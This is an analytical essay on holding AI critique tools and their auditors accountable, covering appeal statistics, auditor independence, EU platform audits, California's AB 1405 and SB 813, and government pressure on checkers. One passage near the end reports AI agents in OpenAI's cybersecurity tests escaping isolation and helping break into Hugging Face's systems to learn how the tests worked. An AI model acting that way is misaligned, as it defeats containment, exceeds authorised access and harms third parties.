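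Many critique tools fall outside all three laws. A Wikipedia source checker that labels a sentence "not supported" makes no significant decision about a person. An LLM judge that lowers a model's ranking affects a company, not an individual. A developer who filters a blog post out of a training dataset doesn't restrict it on a platform. The DSA's appeal rules also probably don't cover a critical note that leaves a post fully visible.

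A student whose university holds a genuine hearing may also fall outside Article 22, because the decision is no longer solely automated. That is sensible if the panel examines the evidence, but a panel that accepts the score without examining it could use its formal role to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. The student's best protection may be the university's own rules, as they were for Newby.

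### What an overturn rate measures

Dispute bodies often publish how many complaints succeed. The OIA's *Trends in complaints* reports that, of the complaints it closed in 2025, it upheld 7% in full or in part and another 13% were settled. Together, these successful complaints make up 20% of the total, or about 28% if we exclude the 29% that students withdrew or the OIA could not consider. The OIA found 61% of complaints about academic discipline not justified. These figures cover all kinds of misconduct, and AI cases are only a small part of them.

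These percentages don't measure how often universities are wrong, because students choose whether to complain. Suppose a university makes 1,000 findings, of which 100 are wrong. If 20 of the wrongly accused students and 18 of the rightly accused complain, and the adjudicator decides every case correctly, the overturn rate is 20 out of 38, or 53%, even though only 10% of the university's findings were wrong.

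Selection can also lower the rate. If the university corrects 15 of the 20 mistakes before they reach an outside body, that body reviews 23 cases and overturns 5, or 22%. The OIA normally considers a complaint only after the university's own procedures have ended, so this selection probably affects its figures.

Whether a student contests a finding depends on confidence as well as innocence. Law students are the group most overrepresented in complaints to the OIA, which suggests that they may feel more comfortable with formal procedures. The figures leave out wrongly accused students who don't know how to complain.

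The same caution applies to published overturn rates from the DSA's dispute bodies. Users decide which removals to contest, and platforms can reverse their most obvious mistakes before a dispute body rules on them. Estimating the underlying error rate would require reviewing a random sample of findings, including uncontested ones.

### Whether appeals are worth having

The right to contest a finding can't correct most mistakes if few people use it. The OIA still receives few complaints about AI, although universities are handling more AI cases internally. The OIA suggests that students may not bother to complain when the penalty is light. That could be a sensible choice for each student, but it leaves small errors uncorrected, and a light first penalty can make a later accusation much more serious.

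One complaint can still protect many people if it leads to a change in the rules. The OIA told the autistic student's university to review its procedures as well as reconsider the case. But students who accept a wrong finding don't alert anyone to it, so institutions need to check uncontested findings too.

Appeals also put the work on the people the tool has already harmed. Newby's only penalty beyond the zero was a workshop, but his parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could lead to expulsion. According to Newsday, the family felt it had "no choice" but to sue. The judge ruled about 14 months after the accusation. *The Algorithm on Trial*, an investigation by the University of Melbourne's student union (UMSU), includes students' accounts of panic and delayed investigations. The university replied that Turnitin is only one piece of evidence.

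Abolishing appeals would leave these students worse off. Institutions can reduce the burden by proving their case before they impose a penalty, providing an adviser, and automatically reviewing any finding that could lead to expulsion. They could also copy the DSA and pay the costs when they lose. Institutions that can't afford to hear challenges properly should probably make fewer accusations.

When the target is powerful, the danger is that it will use appeals to silence critics. If a small charity uses a critique tool to flag misleading claims in a company's advertising, the company could appeal every flag, and the charity might withdraw valid criticism because it can't afford to answer. The complaint procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is also open to people who report content, so a company that asks a platform to remove a critic's post can complain if the platform leaves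 it up.

The EU's Digital Services Act contains some protection against abusive complaints. After a warning, platforms must suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit clearly unfounded ones. Platforms may also refuse to take a dispute to an outside body if a dispute over the same content, on the same grounds, has already been resolved. Neither rule stops a company from filing many different complaints that are weak but not clearly unfounded.

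A fair procedure could treat criticism and punishment differently. A university should normally pause a student's penalty while it hears her appeal, because the penalty may do lasting harm. The charity should be able to leave its criticism online, with a note that the company disputes it and a link to the company's reply. The company would have to identify a specific error, such as a misquotation, and the charity would have to correct any error it found. This still takes the charity time, and a false accusation can hurt a company while the dispute continues. But if criticism disappeared whenever its target appealed, companies with enough lawyers could remove it whether or not it was true.

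## Outside oversight of the checkers

Readers would have more reason to believe the charity's flags if an independent expert had tested its tool. But they would then need a reason to trust the expert, and another to trust whoever vouched for her. Every check seems to need another, and nobody can pay for an endless series.

### Who guards the last guardian

If each guardian watches only the one before, nobody watches the last. The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). On his account, guardians can watch one another instead.

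When a journal buys a citation checker, the parties involved can check one another. Editors use the tool to check authors, authors complain about wrong flags, and the vendor improves the tool because editors can cancel the contract. This works only if each party can see the others' mistakes and gains by reporting them. Authors will readily report a wrong flag, but an author whose bad citation slipped through has no reason to mention it, and neither does the vendor. The arrangement would therefore correct wrong flags, but the journal would still have to pay someone to look for bad citations the tool missed.

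A chain of reviewers may also take less work than it sounds, because each can check a small sample of the previous one's work. Suppose a tool checks 10,000 citations. One reviewer rechecks a random 5% of them, or 500, and a second rechecks 5% of those, or 25. Together they add only about 5% to the number of checks, and a third reviewer would add one or two more citations. This assumes that the samples are random and that the reviewers don't miss the same errors as the tool. If the reviewers are all language models, they may all accept the same bad citation, as all 14 of Jain's judges sometimes accepted the same bad feedback.

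Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, suggests ways to reduce this risk when AI agents write and review scientific papers. Reviewers would come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and each would record a judgement before seeing the others'. Other agents would review the reviews, and an agent would keep its editorial powers only while its record justified them. He admits that scoring reviewers may teach them to conform. These rules are still proposals, and he wants researchers to test such rules on matched groups of agents. He also argues that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for each agent, which fits Bovens's view that software can't be held accountable.

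That person also has to be able to judge the agent's work. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that critical review of AI agents by human peers could become obsolete. They want agents to make claims that others can test and disprove, and they want "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to cope without AI. They all work at Google, which builds such agents, but their warning is unlikely to help Google sell them.

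Extra checks may achieve very little. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power warned that checking can become a ritual in which organisations produce records for auditors, who inspect those records instead of the work. The vendor of an AI detector could pass such an audit by showing a written procedure for false flags, even if nobody has counted them. Power's warning applies where outsiders can't easily tell a thorough audit from an empty one. This is often the case with a large company's "risk management", but it need not be with a critique tool, because a tester can run the tool on texts whose faults are already known.

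### Who pays the auditor

*Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 field scan by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, surveyed 152 people who audit algorithms. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports that 62% of them used existing software tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. Two auditors could therefore easily ask different questions about the same system and both call their work an audit.

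The field scan recommends requiring independent audits against clear standards and disclosing the main findings so that other experts can review them. It also recommends telling people when an algorithm makes decisions about them, creating a standard way to report harm, and involving the people most likely to be harmed. Finally, it recommends evaluating the auditors themselves and perhaps accrediting them.

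Auditors' own software may need checking too. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools and interviewed 35 practitioners. They found many tools for evaluating AI systems and managing standards, but far fewer for discovering harms or pressing a company to act on a finding. Many practitioners had adapted tools or built their own. An auditor who uses a homemade LLM judge to measure a critique tool's error rate introduces a second error rate, the judge's, which is also unmeasured.

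*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in finance, food safety, pollution and other fields. In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firms they audited. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings, so the payment alone may not explain the improvement. The result is still encouraging for anyone worried that every auditor needs another auditor, because these changes together improved accuracy without requiring perfectly honest auditors.

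Other studies in the review reached similar conclusions. Car owners who can choose their inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Forcing auditors to rotate has had mixed results, because an auditor who stays longer also learns more about the firm.

An independent auditor still needs access to information about the system. Every established audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information, but outsiders who examine AI systems often have none. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit of its product. The auditor reviewed documents about a single assessment and did not independently test the data or models, and HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading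 the report. Raji and colleagues argue that if a company picks the auditor, pays for the audit and sets its scope, and the result has few consequences, the audit may be no better than one the company did itself.

Companies often refuse access by citing trade secrets. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this problem for face recognition by having vendors run their models through a special interface that keeps the models protected. The same method would suit critique tools. A tester could submit thousands of essays of known origin to an AI detector and count its mistakes without seeing how the detector works.

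Testers still have to choose the right things to measure. NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups in its regular face recognition tests until outside researchers had published an audit called Gender Shades, so for years vendors could cite official results that did not cover these differences. NIST then found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

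Even auditors who ask the same question may answer it differently. In one study, food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent in a randomised trial.

Raji and colleagues propose an oversight board for AI auditors, modelled on the one Congress created for financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. That board's inspections improved the quality of audits, partly by driving weaker auditors out of the market. There is less evidence for strict entry requirements, and several studies found that tougher licensing of accountants had no meaningful effect on quality. Inspecting auditors' work may therefore matter more than testing them before they start.

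### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, predict that the four biggest accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) will dominate this work.

An auditor's fee can't depend on the result, but the platform chooses the auditor. The EU's detailed rules say that a firm shouldn't be excluded for having audited the platform's finances, a sentence added after the first draft. Terzis and colleagues ask whether an accounting firm would hesitate to criticise Google's or Meta's recommendation system if it also wanted to keep auditing the company's finances.

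The platform also drafts the benchmarks the auditor will judge it by. If the auditor thinks the benchmarks need improvement, the rules steer it towards a "positive with comments" conclusion, so a platform with undemanding benchmarks can still pass. An auditor may leave out parts that it "could not" audit if it explains why. Terzis and colleagues expect auditors to use this exception for the hardest questions, such as a platform's effect on democracy.

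Terzis and colleagues base their predictions on the wording of the rules and the history of accounting, not on completed audits, and auditors may be braver than predicted. The rules also have some strengths. The final report must include the contract between platform and auditor and details of the staff who did the work. Terzis and colleagues would add a list of every document that the auditor requested and the platform withheld. This would take almost no effort and would show readers what the auditor could not examine.

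These audits may cover critique tools indirectly. If a platform moderates posts with Perspective or another company's software, an audit of the platform should cover how well that software works. But the platform may not have that information, and the auditor may pass the assessment to a subcontractor who hopes for more work. A wrong flag could then pass through the software company, the platform, the auditor and the subcontractor, with each assuming that another has checked.

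### Bias laundering

An honest and competent auditor can still give a bad decision more authority than it deserves. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, call this "bias laundering". Someone makes a political choice about what a system should predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor confirms that the system hits the target. The choice then reaches the public with the authority of an audit, even if nobody involved meant to hide anything.

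One example is software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It used the predicted cost of a patient's future care to estimate medical need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A better measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only how well the software predicted costs would have approved it.

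The same thing could happen with critique tools. Suppose a university bans AI-written prose, although its real concern is whether students understand the subject. An auditor finds that the university's detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest essays in every group of students. The university can then say that an independent expert has approved its system for detecting misconduct. A student who used AI to polish an argument she fully understands would still face a hearing, and the audit would make it harder for her to object to the rule.

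Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. They accept that auditors should not make policy, but argue that choosing a target is already a policy decision and that auditors should name whoever made it. This seems right, though their own example suggests that a good technical audit can help expose a poorly chosen target. Researchers exposed the health software just by comparing patients' scores with their actual illnesses, which was the outcome that mattered, instead of with the outcome the software predicted.

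### Registering auditors in California

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of them, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 creates a more selective status, "independent verification organization", for auditors who have shown they can assess an AI system's risks (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

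| | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Timetable | The agency must open the register by 1 January 2029 | The agency must write the rules for designation by 1 January 2028 |
| Who may audit | From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered AI audits | Auditors may apply for the designation, but no developer has to hire one |
| Who can remove an auditor | The agency, which can also refer the case to the Attorney General | The agency, which can suspend or end a designation |
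| Critique tools | The register lists auditors, not software | Applicants must describe the technologies and methods they propose to use |

Both laws try to keep auditors independent. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't seek a job with the company during the audit, or take on an audit if a financial or other relationship would be likely to impair her judgement. Earlier drafts would have also barred her from working for the company for a year afterwards, but the summary of the final version mentions only the period of the audit. SB 813 lets the audited company pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor therefore isn't rewarded for a favourable finding, but she may still hope to be hired again, and that hope made car inspectors lenient.

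In its procedures for removing a verification organisation, the agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity or competence. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and on changes to its funding. AB 1405 lets members of the public report a registered auditor's misconduct, which gives them a way to start an inquiry. Accountants are exempt from some of its rules, and if one breaks the law, the state accountancy board investigates.

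Hardly any of the critique tools described so far fall under these laws. SB 813 defines an auditor as a person or organisation, and a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Turnitin doesn't do this when it scores a student's essay, nor does an LLM when it checks a Wikipedia citation. A critique tool could come under the law if an auditor used it in a covered audit, or if it were itself the AI system being audited. In the first case, the auditor would be responsible for the tool's mistakes.

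SB 813 also makes an audit that followed a standard identified under the law "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The court should therefore treat the audit as evidence, and can still find that a system with a clean audit did harm.

The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary, flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit" and that other states would probably follow. Her description of 2027 may be true of new legislation, but California's register won't restrict anyone until 2029. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Compulsory audits stop companies from refusing to be examined, but if companies can choose their own auditors, the requirement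 also guarantees steady work for lenient ones.

### When the evaluator causes the harm

An evaluator can do damage even if its findings are correct. Disclosures in August and September 2026 revealed security breaches during AI tests that involved Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models. The testing itself caused these breaches, which is a different problem from the usual worry that an evaluator will miss a danger.

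Törnberg recounts an earlier example from OpenAI. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in the company's internal cybersecurity tests were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to learn how the tests worked.

OpenAI was both developer and evaluator, so it had nobody else to blame. When a developer hires an outside evaluator, the developer can blame the evaluator for failing to contain the test, and the evaluator can reply that the developer's model did the damage. SCHUFA and the banks divided responsibility similarly. A company whose systems are breached is not a party to the contract and may struggle to find out who made which decision. The contract should therefore specify, before testing begins, who must contain the model, who can stop the test, who will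 tell the victims and who will compensate them.

California's new laws would help only a little. A verification organisation could lose its designation over a cybersecurity lapse, but an evaluator doesn't need a designation to test models for a developer. A test of what a model can do may not count as a covered audit unless state law makes the test necessary. Even if an evaluator were removed from a list, the company it harmed would still have to negotiate or sue.

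Food safety has a stricter rule, under which the US Food and Drug Administration can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier they certified is later linked to an outbreak. A rule like this gives auditors a strong reason to be careful, but it could also deter them from testing the most dangerous systems, which most need it. Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could limit when auditors are legally liable, while auditors who commit serious violations, such as neglecting security, could lose their credentials. This seems sensible, because evaluators shouldn't face ruin for publishing an honest finding that a company dislikes, but they should be held responsible for letting a test escape onto someone else's computers.

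Tests of critique tools can hurt people. A manager who plants false flags to test an adjudicator and forgets to remove one could cause an innocent author's paper to be rejected. The author would need to know that the flag was a test before she could complain about it.

### One official standard or many checkers

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans and colleagues proposed holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness. Systems would have to avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that they should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Institutions would evaluate the systems before release and judge their statements afterwards. Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda.

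Capture can also be commercial. Terzis and colleagues recall that founders of two of today's largest accounting firms, Deloitte and PwC, helped write an 1868 British law that required railways to use a form of accounting in which their firms specialised. The firms later became major railway auditors. Under SB 813, the working groups that help identify standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know things that officials don't, but they have an interest in standards that their employers can easily meet.

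A single standard makes it harder for companies to shop around for the auditor they like best, a problem Raji and colleagues point out. It also makes tools easier for readers to compare, since they are all tested the same way. But everyone who uses the standard inherits its mistakes, as happened when many developers relied on Perspective's definition of toxicity.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) compares two ways of setting rules for how AI systems reason. A "Platonic" approach imposes correct standards from a privileged point of view and, by default, requires a system to ignore who is making an argument. A "Liberal" approach, which the paper favours, assumes no privileged point of view. It sets procedures that protect open inquiry and lets a system consider the source when it has good reason to. For example, if a critique tool assesses a study of smoking that a tobacco company paid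 for, it should normally judge only the study's reasoning under the Platonic approach, but could also tell the reader who paid under the Liberal one.

Having several standards lets people choose the checker that agrees with them, as some users of Grok and Perplexity seem to do. Two chatbots that each please a different party don't correct each other's mistakes unless somebody compares their answers. Competing tools may also run on the same underlying model, which would make them less independent than they seem.

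A public body could maintain a common test and publish every tool's error rates without ruling on whether any particular statement is true. Vendors would compete on accuracy, and a government that wanted to suppress a claim would gain little by taking control of the body. A government in control could still skew the test by choosing which examples to include, so outsiders would need to see at least some of them. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of SB 813 included a new state commission and audits against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted version has neither, which leaves the agency more room to recognise several standards.

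*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* considers another possibility, placing human intermediaries between AI fact-checkers and the public. An editor in this position may catch some mistakes, but governments and companies can also put pressure on her.

### When governments go after critics

The American company NewsGuard rates the reliability of news websites, and advertisers use its ratings to decide where to advertise. In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from NewsGuard as part of an investigation into advertising boycotts. Later that year the agency let two large advertising companies, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge on condition that they didn't steer advertising according to publishers' political views. NewsGuard complained that the final terms also kept the merged company from using its ratings. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the FTC, arguing that the agency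 was violating the First Amendment by punishing it for its opinions.

The FTC has a legitimate interest here, because competing advertisers who agree to cut off a publisher's revenue may be breaking competition law, and a ratings company could help them do it. NewsGuard's ratings also affect publishers, so it is fair to ask how it produces them and how a publisher can get a mistake corrected. But neither concern requires an agency to restrict who may buy the ratings, since a publisher could show that a particular rating was wrong and a prosecutor could show that particular advertisers had colluded.

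Oversight of checkers is dangerous because a government can use the powers that hold them accountable to punish them. A hostile official can target a checker whose findings embarrass his party, and the cost of responding may silence a small organisation even if it has done nothing wrong.

California's SB 813 requires the agency to consider conduct that "reasonably calls into question" an auditor's objectivity when it decides whether to remove her. The agency needs this power to deal with auditors who sell favourable reports, but a dishonest official could use it against an auditor who criticises a company with friends in government. The law leaves the agency to write the removal procedures, so the auditor's protection will depend heavily on whether those procedures require specific evidence, give her a chance to answer and let an independent body review the decision.

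Removing an auditor for measurable failures is safer than removing her for bias, because other people can check the failures but not an official's bare claim that she lacks objectivity. For example, if she reported that a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays, another tester can repeat the measurement and show that the real figure is 10%.
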